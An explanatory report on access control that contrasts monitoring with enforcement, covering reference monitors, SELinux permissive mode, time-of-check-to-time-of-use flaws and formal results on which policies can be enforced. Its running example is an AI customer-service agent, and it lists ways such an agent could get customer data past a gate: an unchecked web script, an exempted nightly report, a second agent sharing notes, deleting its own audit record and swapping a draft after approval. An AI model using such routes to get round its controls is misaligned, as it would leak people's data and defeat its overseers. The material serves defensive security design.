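# Monitoring versus enforcement in access control: why a system that only watches cannot prevent what it does not gate

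## Watching, recording and gating an action

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data, programs and machines. The *subject* is the person, program or AI system whose actions the rules restrict. The *resource* is what the subject acts on. OASIS, an international standards body, defines it as any "data, service or system component". An *action* is a single thing the subject does to a resource, such as opening a file or sending a message.

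Whether an action is allowed can also depend on the actions before it. A bank may let its clerks create and approve payments but forbid a clerk from approving a payment they created. Computer scientists therefore describe a running system by its *trace*, the sequence of actions it has carried out so far. A *policy* is a rule that sorts possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. An action is forbidden if adding it would turn an allowed trace into a forbidden one.

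*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) defines a policy as a set of traces, P. When the system has produced the trace τ and an action a is about to happen, the mechanism enforcing the policy must decide whether τa, the trace τ with a added at the end, is still in P. Its decision can depend only on τ and a, not on later actions.

Deciding whether an action is allowed is separate from enforcing that decision. The mechanisms that organisations use differ in what happens to an action once it is judged forbidden.

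A *monitoring* mechanism checks actions against the policy but cannot block them, so a forbidden action still goes ahead. In an *audit*, somebody reviews records of past actions to establish what happened and who is answerable for it. An *enforcement* mechanism lets an action run only after it has confirmed that the policy allows it, so a forbidden action never runs. A *gate* is the point where an action has to wait and where the mechanism can block it.

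Speed and accuracy do not determine whether a system monitors or enforces. A paper form that sits on a manager's desk for a week is enforcement if the money is not released until the manager signs, while a system that reaches a correct verdict in a microsecond is still only a monitor if the action can proceed without it.

### A customer database and two ways out

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's structured requests, known as *tool calls*. The agent can read the customer database (*read*), send email (*send*), and run a script that posts to the web (*post*). The company does not want customer records to leak, so its policy is that nothing may leave after a read.

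Under this policy, an agent can send and post until it reads, after which it can do neither. This forbids even harmless messages, such as an email about the office lunch, if a read came first. But the policy is easy to check because a mechanism only has to record whether a read has happened, without analyzing the content of any message.

A customer complains about a late parcel. The agent looks up their record at 10:00 and at 10:01 emails a summary, including the customer's home address, to an outside email address.

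In the simplest deployment, the company logs the time, tool and arguments of every tool call. Nobody checks the log against the policy until Friday, when a compliance officer reviews the week's entries and finds that an agent sent an email after reading records. The officer can establish which records the agent read, where the email went and who set the agent up, but the email has been in a stranger's inbox for days.

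The company might add an alert. A program checks each new line of the log against the policy, and an operator's phone buzzes one second after the send. The operator can then, for example, shut the agent down before it sends a second email, or call the recipient and ask for the first one to be deleted. If the agent was about to mail out the whole database, the alert may have saved almost all of it. But the mail server had accepted the 10:01 email before the alert program had a line to read, so the alert could not prevent that email any more than the log could.

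Or the company changes the mail tool itself, so that every send must pass a check. The agent issues the same tool call at 10:01. The check looks up whether a read has happened, finds that one has, returns an error to the agent and hands nothing to the mail server. The trace is still just *read*, which the policy allows. (The log may well contain a line about the attempt. A trace contains only the actions that a system has carried out, so a refused attempt is no part of it.)

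After receiving an error, the agent may try something else. The system checks only calls to send, so if the agent now runs its script and posts the summary to a web page, nothing refuses the call. The company therefore enforces "no email after a read", which is narrower than the policy it wrote down. For posts, it has only the log and the alert.

### One policy, with and without force

The log, the alert and the check differ in when the verdict comes, who looks at it and which software produces it. SELinux, an access-control system inside the Linux kernel, removes these differences. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs go through it to reach files, network connections and one another. SELinux labels every subject and every resource, and a central policy determines what subjects with one label may do to resources with another.

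An administrator can run SELinux in enforcing or permissive mode. According to *SELinux states and modes* in Red Hat's Linux documentation, permissive mode acts as if the policy were being enforced, including labelling objects and logging denials, but it doesn't actually deny any operations.

The source code shows how little separates the two. In version 6.2 of the Linux kernel, an ordinary permission check runs as follows in either mode:

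1. A program requests access, for example to write to a file. The kernel looks in a cache for an earlier decision on that combination of labels and type of resource. If it finds none, it computes one from the policy.
2. From the permissions requested, the kernel strikes out those that the policy allows. If any are left over, the request violates the policy, and the kernel calls a short function named `avc_denied`.
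3. In enforcing mode, that function returns the error code for "permission denied", and the access fails. In permissive mode it returns zero, the code for success, and the access proceeds.

The two modes differ only in the last step. In both, the kernel applies the same policy at the same point and reaches the same verdict before the access takes place. Determining in advance that an action is forbidden therefore does not prevent it. The action must also depend on the verdict, and here one branch in one function creates that dependence.

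The switch between permissive and enforcing modes need not cover a whole machine. Administrators can make a single class of programs permissive while the rest of the system enforces, and kernel developers can flag a particular check as strict, so its denials are enforced in both modes. Knowing that a server runs SELinux is therefore not enough to tell whether a given check can block an action.

Smalley (2014), in *selinux*, the note to a change in the kernel code, pointed out that a log line reading "denied" did not show whether the kernel had refused the access or let it through in permissive mode. His change added a field to the message to record which had happened. Before that, an administrator could not tell from the "denied" lines alone how many violations had been completed.

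Permissive logs can also omit many of the requests that enforcement would deny. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* states that permissive mode reports only the first of a series of identical denials. This is because the kernel function `avc_denied`, before returning zero, writes the offending permission into the cache as granted, so identical requests no longer count as violations while that entry lasts.

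Permissive mode, which logs denials without enforcing them, can record more denials than enforcing mode. If a program isn't allowed to read a directory, enforcing mode blocks it, and the program might stop after that one denial. In permissive mode, the same program goes on to read the directory and triggers more denials for the files in it. The permissive log then includes access attempts that the program would not have made under enforcement.

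Permissive mode is a sensible way to find mistakes in a policy before enforcing it. Rules may be missing, or files may lack the labels that the rules refer to, and Red Hat notes that a machine that goes straight from no SELinux to enforcing mode may fail to boot. Its procedure is to run in permissive mode first, look for denials, repair the labels, and switch to enforcing mode once the denials have gone. Red Hat also states that the system lacks SELinux's protection while it is in permissive mode.

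Browsers give website owners a similar way to test a content security policy before applying it. The policy is a set of rules that a site sends with a page to restrict what the page may load and run. If the site sends the rules under a separate "report-only" header, the browser reports violations without enforcing the rules, according to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*.

### The decision and its binding force

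Engineers have names for the two functions that permissive mode separates, deciding and enforcing. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, which the internet standards body IETF published in January 2000, calls the place where a system makes policy decisions the *policy decision point* and the place where it enforces them the *policy enforcement point*. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the same terms. The decision point evaluates the applicable policies and computes an answer, and the enforcement point applies that answer when a subject requests a protected resource. In the OASIS glossary for XACML, its language for writing access policies, the enforcement point both requests the decision and carries it out.

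The decision point can therefore be separate from the enforcement point, even on another continent. The enforcement point has to be in the path of the action, because otherwise it cannot block the action.

SELinux has the same division under other names. Loscocco and Smalley (2001), in *Security Architecture*, describe a "security server" that contains the policy logic, and "object managers" that get decisions from it and control access accordingly. The object managers are ordinary parts of the kernel, such as the file system and the code for network connections. In permissive mode, the security server still decides and the object managers still check, but they receive a success code whatever the decision was.

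Basin and colleagues describe the same split as two kinds of message. When a mechanism controls an action, the system can send it a query and hold the action until it replies "permit" or "deny"; after a "deny", the system turns to an alternative. When a mechanism can only observe an action, the system carries the action out and sends a notification. If the notification reveals a violation, they write, the mechanism detects it but cannot prevent it.

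The customer-service agent's alert runs on notifications, and the check on its mail tool runs on queries. The company could use the same program, with the same rule, to answer both. A better monitor would not fix a leak, because it improves only the decision point. It would make fewer mistakes about which emails break the policy, but those emails would still go out.

The phrase "observation-based access control" can mean different things because it does not name one standard model. It can mean control that relies on watching, where a system observes what subjects do and somebody reacts. Such control has no binding force. The phrase can also mean a verdict computed from what a verifier observes. This second sense describes the evidence behind a decision and leaves open whether any action waits for it. Here the phrase has the first sense unless stated otherwise.

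Telling an agent to ask for permission before it acts does not enforce the answer. Suppose the company leaves the mail tool unchanged and instead instructs the agent, in its prompt, to query the decision point before every send and obey the answer. The agent may do so for months, but the mail tool would still work if the agent skipped the query or sent the message after receiving a "deny". To enforce the decision, the company has to put the enforcement point in software that the agent cannot alter or bypass, which is most of what security engineers mean by a *reference monitor*.

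## What a gate needs in order to prevent anything

The idea of a reference monitor comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report on military computers. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same machines. Until then it had mostly avoided the problem by requiring every user to be cleared for the most secret file on the system. Anderson reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system was secure enough for the Air Force to drop that precaution.

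The designers of those systems built their controls to contain accidents. The panel was thinking of a malicious user with a valid account who writes programs to get around the controls. Locking the computer room doesn't stop such a person, so the defence has to be in the software that runs users' programs.

Anderson's reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that any mechanism implementing the reference monitor always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests".

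If the company's check on its mail tool does not meet every one of these requirements, the agent may still be able to get the customer's address out.

### Always invoked

The agent's script can bypass the mail check by posting to the web. The company can fix this by putting the same check in front of the script, but it may then undo the fix by granting an exemption. Suppose a reporting program emails the contents of a shared folder to an outside accountant every night. The program has to read customer records, so the check would block it, and the IT department exempts it. If the agent can save files, it can put its summary in that folder at 10:01. The check doesn't block this because nothing has left the company yet, and the reporting program emails the summary out at midnight.

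Under Anderson's rule, any program the mechanism skips counts as part of the security apparatus and must, like the mechanism, be tamperproof and small enough to verify. The company would have to examine the reporting program as carefully as the check itself, including who can write to the folder.

Two subjects can also do together what the gate would stop either from doing alone. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes problems he met while building Janus, a tool that confines untrusted programs. In one example, a program can read sensitive data but has no network access, while another has network access but can't read the data. If both can use the same part of the file system, they can use it as a channel to leak the data.

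If the company's check tracked each agent separately, two agents sharing a notebook would create this problem. One agent could read the customer's record and write the address in the notebook. The other could then copy the address into an email, and the check would permit it because that agent had never read the database.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement *complete mediation* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and stated it as a design principle: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to the whole life of a system, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A mail tool breaks the principle if it sends email unchecked whenever the decision point is down for repairs, even if it checks every email at other times. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If the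 agent can issue a call under another agent's name, the check will look up the wrong record.

A system can save time by storing the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be sceptical of such proposals, because the system has to update its stored results whenever somebody's authority changes. Suppose the company's check looks up the agent's record when a session starts at 9:55, finds no read, and stores "may send" until the session ends. The agent reads the customer's record at 10:00, and the email goes out at 10:01 because the system is still using the 9:55 result. SELinux also caches decisions, which is safe only if the kernel discards old entries when the policy changes.

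Long accesses raise a similar difficulty. Janus decides whether to allow access when a program opens a file, and the program then keeps using it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if the owner withdraws permission during that use, letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file contains sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may severely disrupt their work.

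### Tamperproof

The company's check relies on a record of whether the agent has read the database. If that record is a file in the agent's working folder, the agent can delete it after the read. The mail tool still runs the check before every email, and the check applies the right rule, but it finds no record of a read and permits the email. The agent might delete the file without malice, while clearing out its temporary files.

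The company therefore has to keep the agent from changing anything that could alter the verdict or its effect. This includes the check's code, its policy, the records it consults, and any switch that turns refusals into warnings, like SELinux's permissive mode. An agent with administrator rights on the machine could probably change all of them. Anderson had the same worry about the operating systems of 1972, which a hostile user could modify to bypass or suspend their own controls.

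### Small enough to verify

Suppose the check starts with a single rule. Staff complain about blocked emails, and over a year the company adds exceptions for internal addresses, automatic replies, and anyone who has written to customer service before. Each seems reasonable, but a stranger can now write in, pretend to be the customer and ask for the order details. The agent looks up the record and replies, and the check permits the reply.

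Ordinary use rarely reveals such mistakes because, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, people don't normally attempt improper accesses. They concluded that somebody has to inspect the software line by line, which is practical only if the design is small and simple.

Hiring people to attack a system cannot show that it is secure. Anderson reported that every known attempt by such "tiger teams" had succeeded. He argued that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the team might have missed a flaw.

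Fully verified programs can be very small. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026, translated from a 2012 survey) describes Kit as the first operating-system kernel whose program researchers verified directly. Kit had about 300 lines of machine language. The researchers used a theorem prover to show, among other things, that its tasks stay independent of each other. Such proofs take a lot of work because people have to construct them by hand.

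Anderson's example, the operating system GCOS III, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, and it failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counts as the gate, it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

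### The gap between check and use

A gate can cover every path and still approve one action while the system carries out another. This can happen in Janus, which intercepts *system calls*, the requests programs make to the kernel to reach files and networks. The technique is called *system-call interposition*. When a confined program tries to open a file, a kernel module puts the program to sleep and notifies a separate Janus process, which inspects the request. If Janus allows the call, the kernel resumes it. Otherwise, the program gets an error.

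An interception tool's denial is reliable, but after an approval the kernel may act on something other than what the tool checked. A program usually specifies a file by giving the address in memory where it has stored the file's name. A simple interception tool reads the name at that address to make its decision, and the kernel reads it again to open the file. If another part of the program changes the name between the two reads, the kernel opens a file the tool never approved.

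A name can also stay the same but come to refer to something else. For example, it may be an alias that somebody points at a different file. Security engineers call both problems *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* flaws.

In the notation of Basin and colleagues, the mechanism has decided whether the trace τa is in the policy P. By the time the system acts, τ may have grown to τ′, or the action a may have changed to a′. The system then produces τ′a′, which the mechanism has not checked against P.

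Both changes could happen to the company's mail tool. Suppose the tool takes a draft's number, and the agent can issue several tool calls at once. The agent asks to send a draft about the office lunch. The check finds that the agent has not read the customer's record and permits the email. Before the tool fetches the draft, the agent reads the record and pastes the customer's address into the draft. The tool then sends the address, even though the check was correct when it ran.

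Watson tested how often this matters in practice in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). The tools he studied appear to meet Anderson's requirements because they run inside the kernel, intercept every system call, and avoid complex changes to the rest of the kernel. Watson found timing flaws of this sort in 16 of the 23 Unix security modules that came with one toolkit, and he bypassed the protections of two other tools. Modules that relied only on the number identifying the type of system call were safe, because the tool and the kernel use the same copy of that number.

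The gap affects logs as well. Watson tested a tool that recorded the commands users ran with another user's rights, and he could make it record commands different from the ones that ran. An alert or audit based on such a log would rely on false information.

To fix the flaw, designers have to make the system execute exactly what the mechanism checked. Garfinkel did this in Janus by copying a call's arguments into kernel memory, where the confined program cannot change them. Janus checks the copy, and the kernel then uses that same copy. The code for this took up about a quarter of a kernel module of fewer than 2,000 lines. Copying stops the program from changing a name in the arguments after the check, but the name can still come to refer to something else.

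Another repair is for the mechanism to carry out the action itself. The program asks a trusted process to open the file, and that process opens it and returns the result. Watson also described a more thorough repair, which puts the check inside the kernel, where the kernel uses the resource. The kernel can then lock the resource so that nothing changes between the check and the use. SELinux takes this approach. Watson cautioned that it doesn't eliminate all timing flaws, but it lets designers avoid those that come with interception.

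The company could make the mail tool copy the draft, check the copy and send that same copy. This would keep the address out of the lunch email. The agent could still read a record between the check and the send, which would break the policy as written even though the email is harmless. To prevent this too, the company has to delay reads until the mail server has accepted the message.

Linux's seccomp facility now includes a feature that resembles Janus. The kernel can hold a program's system call and notify another process, the supervisor, which can return an error, perform the action on the program's behalf, or tell the kernel to continue with the original call. The Linux man-pages entry *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that "this mechanism must not be used to make security policy decisions", because an attacker can rewrite the call's arguments while it waits to continue.

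The mechanism isn't tamperproof either. According to the manual page, if the program can install its own filter whose verdict takes precedence, the kernel may never notify the supervisor.

The feature is meant for actions the supervisor performs on the program's behalf, such as attaching a disk that the program isn't allowed to attach itself. According to the Linux man-pages, a supervisor should answer "continue" only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block the call if its arguments became unsafe. The supervisor's permission then doesn't let the program do anything it couldn't have done anyway.

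### Prevention without observation

The mechanisms described so far inspect an action before allowing it, but prevention doesn't require inspection. A process with no network connection cannot send anything over the network, so nobody has to monitor its messages or decide which ones break the policy.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The company wants much the same from its agent. It could run the agent in a process that can connect only to the customer database. The agent might still compose an email containing the customer's address, but it could not send it.

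A *capability* allows finer control. It is an unforgeable token that names a resource and lets whoever holds it use that resource. An ordinary file name grants no permission, and anybody can write it down, so the system has to look up whether the person using it has permission. If the company starts the agent with a capability for the database and none for the mail server, the agent cannot use the mail server because it has no token to present.

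These designs still depend on someone's earlier decision about what to give the process. The system then stops the action without anyone watching, and without a log, the company may never learn that the agent tried.

However, a fixed set of connections or capabilities fits some policies badly. The company's policy allows the agent to send an email and then read a record. If the agent never has both the mail server and the database, the company also blocks this harmless sequence. To allow it, the system has to revoke the agent's mail capability at the first read, which requires detecting the read but not inspecting the emails.

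A process can also receive access from another process. On Unix systems, a program can pass a file it has opened to another program. Garfinkel found that a tool that overlooks this route may let a program obtain files or network connections without any check. The company therefore has to control which capabilities the agent starts with and who can give it more.

### Listing the paths

Anderson's requirements suggest a practical test, which is to list every path to the effect you want to prevent and check whether each one waits for a decision. The list should start from the effect, which here is customer data reaching an outsider, because a list that started from the company's tools would probably miss the paths that nobody thinks of as tools. Garfinkel's list for Unix includes crashes. A program that cannot open any file can still create one by crashing if the system saves a copy of its memory.

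For the customer-service agent, the list might begin like this:

| Path by which a customer's record could leave | Does it wait for a decision? |
|---|---|
| The mail tool | Yes, on every call |
| The script that posts to the web | No, unless the company adds the check there too |
| The nightly report to the accountant | No, because the IT department exempted it |
| A second agent that shares a notebook | Yes, but the decision ignores what the other agent has read |
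| Error reports that go to a software supplier | No |
| Prompts that go to an outside provider of the language model | No |

A gate's approval is enough only if the agent cannot alter the decision and the system executes what the gate approved. If a process has no connection or capability for a path, that path doesn't exist and needs no check.

The length of the list depends on what the subject can do. Anderson thought that the Air Force could run a reasonably secure query system even on the machines of 1972, if its users could only enter query commands and could not write programs. The remaining danger was a trap door planted in the software. An agent with a few fixed tools is in a similar position to those users. If it can write and run its own code, the company has to consider every system call the code could make.

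Nobody can be certain such a list is complete, so it matters what happens to unlisted paths. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default and listing what to permit. Under that rule, if the company forgets to list a new calendar tool, the tool won't work and somebody will complain. If the company instead lists only what to forbid, the same oversight lets the agent send invitations containing customer addresses, possibly without anyone noticing.

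The company can also shorten the list by putting a gate where many paths meet. Hashimoto and colleagues note that an operating system is hard to bypass because it lies beneath all the other software. A gate on the machine's outside network connection would cover emails, web posts, invitations and error reports at once. It would handle packets rather than emails, but the company's policy doesn't depend on what a message contains, so the gate could close the connection at the first read.

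That would also cut the agent off from its language model, if the model runs on an outside provider's computers. Once the agent has read the customer's record, its prompts contain that record, and it cannot write its reply without sending those prompts to the model. The company would have to exempt this connection, and by Anderson's rule the provider would then be part of the company's security apparatus.

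## The proof that observing an action is not enough to stop it

The company's mail check can refuse an email, but its alert can only report one, so the alert prevents nothing. The computer scientists who worked out the exact conditions for enforcing a policy also found two less obvious results. Even a mechanism that can halt the whole program cannot enforce some policies, and a mechanism can sometimes prevent an action it has no power to refuse.

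### What a mechanism can enforce by halting a program

The formal work began with Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper studies execution monitoring, Schneider's term for mechanisms that observe each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if that step would break the policy. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls but excludes compilers and other tools that analyse a program's code, because they use information about steps the program has yet to take.

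An execution monitor knows only the trace so far and the next step. From this, Schneider derived three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

1. The policy must judge each trace on its own. The monitor sees a single run of the program, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares this run with others the program might have produced.
2. Once a trace is forbidden, every continuation of it must be forbidden too. Suppose a policy forbids a trace but allows a longer one that begins with it. The monitor cannot let the program pass through the forbidden trace on the way to the allowed one, because the program might stop there.
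3. Every forbidden trace must become forbidden after a finite number of steps. A monitor that had to see an infinite run before objecting would never object.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*. Whenever a trace σ violates it, some finite beginning of σ already does, and no later action can repair the violation. If σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ, and P for the set of allowed traces, then:

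σ ∉ P ⟹ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

The company's policy that nothing may leave after a read is a safety property. If the agent reads a record and then sends an email, the violation is complete as soon as the email is sent.

"Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property. The agent could still reply however long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never declare the policy broken. Schneider's example is a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee that the seller provides it, because the seller may do nothing.

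One of Schneider's policies is almost the company's own: a program may not send messages after it has read a file. He drew it as an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows for the steps that lead from one to another:

```
start --> [no file read] ---- FileRead ----> [file read]
          stays here on any                  stays here on any
          step except FileRead               step except Send
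```

The monitor runs this automaton alongside the program. Before each step, the monitor looks for an arrow out of the current state that matches the step. If it finds one, the program takes the step and the automaton moves along the arrow. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. The "file read" state has no outgoing arrow for Send, so a program that has read a file cannot send.

The company's mail tool returns an error instead of terminating the agent. According to Schneider, giving monitors this option as well does not change which policies they can enforce. He also showed that monitors running side by side enforce all their policies. The company could therefore put one automaton on the mail tool and another on the web script, as long as it reports every read to both.

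Schneider's "execution monitoring" is enforcement in this report's terms, because he explicitly assumes that the monitor can stop the program from producing further steps. His theorem shows a limit on what gates can enforce, and it doesn't imply that a log or an alert can enforce a safety property.

He illustrated the assumption with a deadline. Suppose a policy forbids denying anyone a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, since the violation is complete once the time has run out. But no execution monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the deadline counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

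### Actions a mechanism can see but not stop

Basin and colleagues built a general theory from this problem. They call an action *controllable* if a mechanism can refuse it, and *only-observable* if the mechanism can observe it but not refuse it. A clock tick is only-observable for every mechanism, but the classification of other actions depends on the mechanism. For example, most parts of a computer system can detect that an administrator has given somebody a new role but cannot prevent it. For the company's mail check, *send* is controllable and *post* is only-observable.

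They then asked when a mechanism can enforce a policy exactly. Exact enforcement requires both *soundness*, meaning the mechanism lets no forbidden trace happen, and *transparency*, meaning it stops no allowed trace. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that refuses everything is sound if nothing can bypass it, and a gate that refuses nothing is transparent.

In their definition, Σ is the set of all actions, and O is the set of those the mechanism can only observe. U is the set of traces the system could produce if nothing intervened, including every beginning of each trace. The mechanism uses a program M, which reads a finite trace and accepts or rejects it, and A is the set of traces M accepts. trunc(A) is the set of traces in A whose beginnings are all in A too, which are the traces the system can reach without a rejection along the way.

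The policy P is enforceable if some M meets four conditions:

- **ε ∈ A.** M accepts the empty trace ε, in which nothing has happened yet.
- **M halts on every trace in (trunc(A)·Σ) ∩ U.** Whenever the system has come this far without a rejection and is about to act, M reaches a verdict.
- **M accepts every trace in (trunc(A)·O) ∩ U.** If the next action is only observable, M has to accept it.
- **cl(trunc(A)) ∩ U = P ∩ U.** The traces that get through are exactly the allowed ones. Here cl adds the infinite traces whose finite beginnings all get through, since some systems run for ever.

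M has to accept only-observable actions because they happen even if an alert flags them as forbidden. The definition therefore counts everything the mechanism cannot stop as accepted, and the last condition tests whether all of it is allowed. That condition includes both soundness (nothing forbidden gets through) and transparency (everything allowed gets through).

Basin and colleagues work through two policies for a system with five actions: *login*, *fail*, *request*, *deliver* and *tick*, which marks the passing of one time unit. The mechanism can stop *login*, *request* and *deliver*, but it can only observe *fail* and *tick*.

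The login policy forbids logins for 3 time units after a failure. A trace breaks it if a login follows a failure with three or fewer ticks in between. Three ticks are too few because they can pass in little more than two time units if the failure comes just before a tick. To enforce the policy, the mechanism starts counting ticks at every failure and refuses logins until it has counted four. It cannot stop the failure or the clock, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can break the policy.

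The policy on deliveries is that every request must lead to a delivery within 3 time units. A trace breaks it if more than three ticks follow a request without a delivery. Suppose some M could enforce this, and consider the trace

*request, tick, tick, tick*

This trace is allowed, because the delivery may still come, so a transparent M has to accept it. If the next action is another tick, M has to accept that too, because ticks are only observable. It has then accepted

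*request, tick, tick, tick, tick*

which is forbidden, so M is not sound. No program can meet all four conditions for this policy.

Both policies are safety properties, so Schneider's three conditions do not distinguish them. They differ in which action completes the violation. Basin and colleagues therefore require more than ordinary safety. Every forbidden trace must have a finite beginning that no allowed trace shares and that does not end in an action the system can only observe. They proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets this requirement, allows the empty trace, and lets a program decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of an allowed one.

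This gives an easy test for a policy drawn as a simple automaton like Schneider's. The policy cannot be enforced if the system can reach a state from which an only-observable action has no arrow. The company's policy has such a state after a read, where neither *send* nor *post* has an arrow and the mail check cannot stop a post.

The same test can rule out policies that rely on repairing damage. In another of their examples, a system that suffers a failure must undo all its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A mechanism that could stop failures could enforce this policy. But if it can only observe them, it cannot prevent a second failure from interrupting the undoing, which would violate the policy.

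### When every action is only observable

The log and the alert cannot stop anything, so for them O contains every action. Basin and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their definition:

1. M accepts the empty trace, so the empty trace is in trunc(A).
2. Take any trace τ in trunc(A), and suppose the system could carry out the action a next. Because a is only observable, M has to accept τa. Since M has also accepted every beginning of τa, that trace is in trunc(A) too.
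3. Starting from the empty trace and repeating step 2, one action at a time, we reach every finite trace in U. M therefore accepts all of them.
4. Every finite beginning of an infinite trace in U is also in U, so M accepts all those beginnings, and cl(trunc(A)) contains the infinite trace as well. Everything in U gets through.
5. By the last condition, what gets through must equal P ∩ U. Therefore U = P ∩ U, which means that every trace the system could produce is allowed.

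A mechanism that only observes therefore cannot enforce a policy that the system could break, even if the mechanism detects every violation without error.

The derivation assumes that installing the mechanism does not change U. An employee who knows about the log may decide not to leak anything, which would remove some traces from U. This deterrence works through the employee's expectations rather than through M's verdict on an action. If an operator can shut the agent down when the alert goes off, the agent's later actions may be controllable, depending on how fast the operator is, but the 10:01 email is still only observable.

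### Preventing an action by refusing an earlier one

Most real mechanisms can stop some actions but not others. For a mechanism whose only power is to refuse actions, the central argument runs as follows:

1. To prevent a forbidden trace, the mechanism has to refuse at least one action in it.
2. The mechanism cannot refuse an action that it only observes.
3. Therefore, if the mechanism only observes every action in a forbidden trace, it cannot prevent that trace.

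Despite this proof, a mechanism may still be able to prevent a harmful action it does not gate by refusing an earlier action in the trace.

Suppose the company can put a check on the database but not on the web script, and it wants to prevent the trace *read, post*. Although it cannot refuse the post, it can prevent the trace by refusing the read.

Once the gate permits a single read, the agent can run its script and nothing can stop it, so the only sound course is to refuse every read. But this gives up transparency, because it also blocks reads that the policy allows, those after which nothing leaves. The agent can then no longer look up a customer's record to find out what happened to the parcel.

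The company gives up less if the harmful action depends on something else it can withhold. Suppose the website accepts a post only with a password, which the agent has to fetch from a password store. Call this action *fetch*, and suppose the company can refuse it. The company can then allow whichever the agent asks for first, read or fetch, and refuse the other for the rest of the session, so that no agent can both read a record and get the password in the same session.

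This is sound and lets the agent answer most customers, but it is still not transparent, because it refuses a read to an agent that would have fetched the password and never posted again.

It is also sound only if every post needs the password. If the website keeps the agent logged in from an earlier session, the agent can post without fetching the password, and *read, post* is possible again. Schneider gave a similar warning about his own automaton. A program might have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the definition of Send has to include them all.

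### The most a gate can guarantee

Control engineers had already studied this problem. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control*, a theory of how to restrict a system when the supervisor can disable only some of its events. In a factory, for example, a supervisor can stop a machine from starting a job but cannot stop it from breaking down.

Ramadge and Wonham called a desired behaviour *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. Let K be the desired set of traces, K̄ the set of all their beginnings, Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events, and L the set of traces the system could produce without a supervisor. The condition is then:

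K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

This closely matches Basin and colleagues' requirement that M accept every only-observable action, which can be written (trunc(A)·O) ∩ U ⊆ A. They note that control theory often divides actions in similar ways, though they knew of no earlier work that applied such a division to policy enforcement.

In supervisory control, even a desired behaviour that fails the condition has a largest controllable part, although that part may be empty. Any union of controllable parts is also controllable, because each trace in the union belongs to one of the parts, and an uncontrollable event cannot take it out of that part. The union of all the controllable parts is therefore the largest. A supervisor that enforces this largest part is sound and refuses no more than soundness requires.

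For a policy drawn as an automaton, an engineer can find this part by deleting states:

1. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event would break the policy.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until no such state remains.
3. Have the supervisor refuse every controllable event that leads to a deleted state.

If the company cannot refuse posts, it has to delete the "read" state, because a post from there breaks the policy. It can keep the "no read" state, because it can refuse the read that leads from there to "read". If it could not refuse reads either, it would also have to delete "no read", and since the system starts in that state, nothing would be left to enforce.

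In the delivery example, the deletions start with the state three ticks after an undelivered request, because one more tick would break the policy. The states after two ticks, one tick and no ticks follow in that order. The remaining system refuses every request, so it never makes a late delivery.

The company's options look like this:

| Actions the company can refuse | Largest behaviour that never breaks "nothing leaves after a read" |
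|---|---|
| *send* and *post* | Everything the policy allows |
| *send* and *read* | Any number of sends and posts, but no reads |
| *send*, *read* and *fetch*, if every post needs an earlier fetch | A read or a fetch in each session but not both, and no sends after a read |
| *send* only | None |

If the company can refuse sends and reads but not posts, the mail check adds nothing to the guarantee, because the agent never reads and the check therefore never has anything to refuse.

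The mail check can still be useful. These results concern what holds in every trace the system could produce, including those in which the agent looks for another way out. A careless agent that puts an address in an email may never try the web script. If the company is mainly worried about carelessness, it could reasonably permit reads, keep the mail check, and accept that the check enforces its policy only for email.

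### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can not only permit or refuse an action but also hold it back and release it later, or carry out actions the program never requested. They modelled these monitors as *edit automata* and compared them with *truncation automata*, which can only accept an action or halt the program. When a monitor must leave allowed traces unchanged, truncation automata can enforce only safety properties, while edit automata can enforce some non-safety properties as well.

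Suppose the company wants the agent to archive a copy of each email at some point after sending it. This is not a safety property, because the agent can always file the copy later. A gate that must decide on each email immediately cannot enforce this requirement, since the agent may never archive an email the gate permits, and the gate may refuse an email that the agent would have archived properly.

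An edit automaton can hold the email in an outbox while the agent continues as if it had been sent. When the agent files the copy, the automaton releases the email and the copy together, but if the agent never files the copy, the email is never sent.

The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Such a policy allows an infinite trace exactly when it allows infinitely many of the trace's finite beginnings. In the archive example, the trace is allowed again each time the agent files its copies, so the monitor can then release what it has held.

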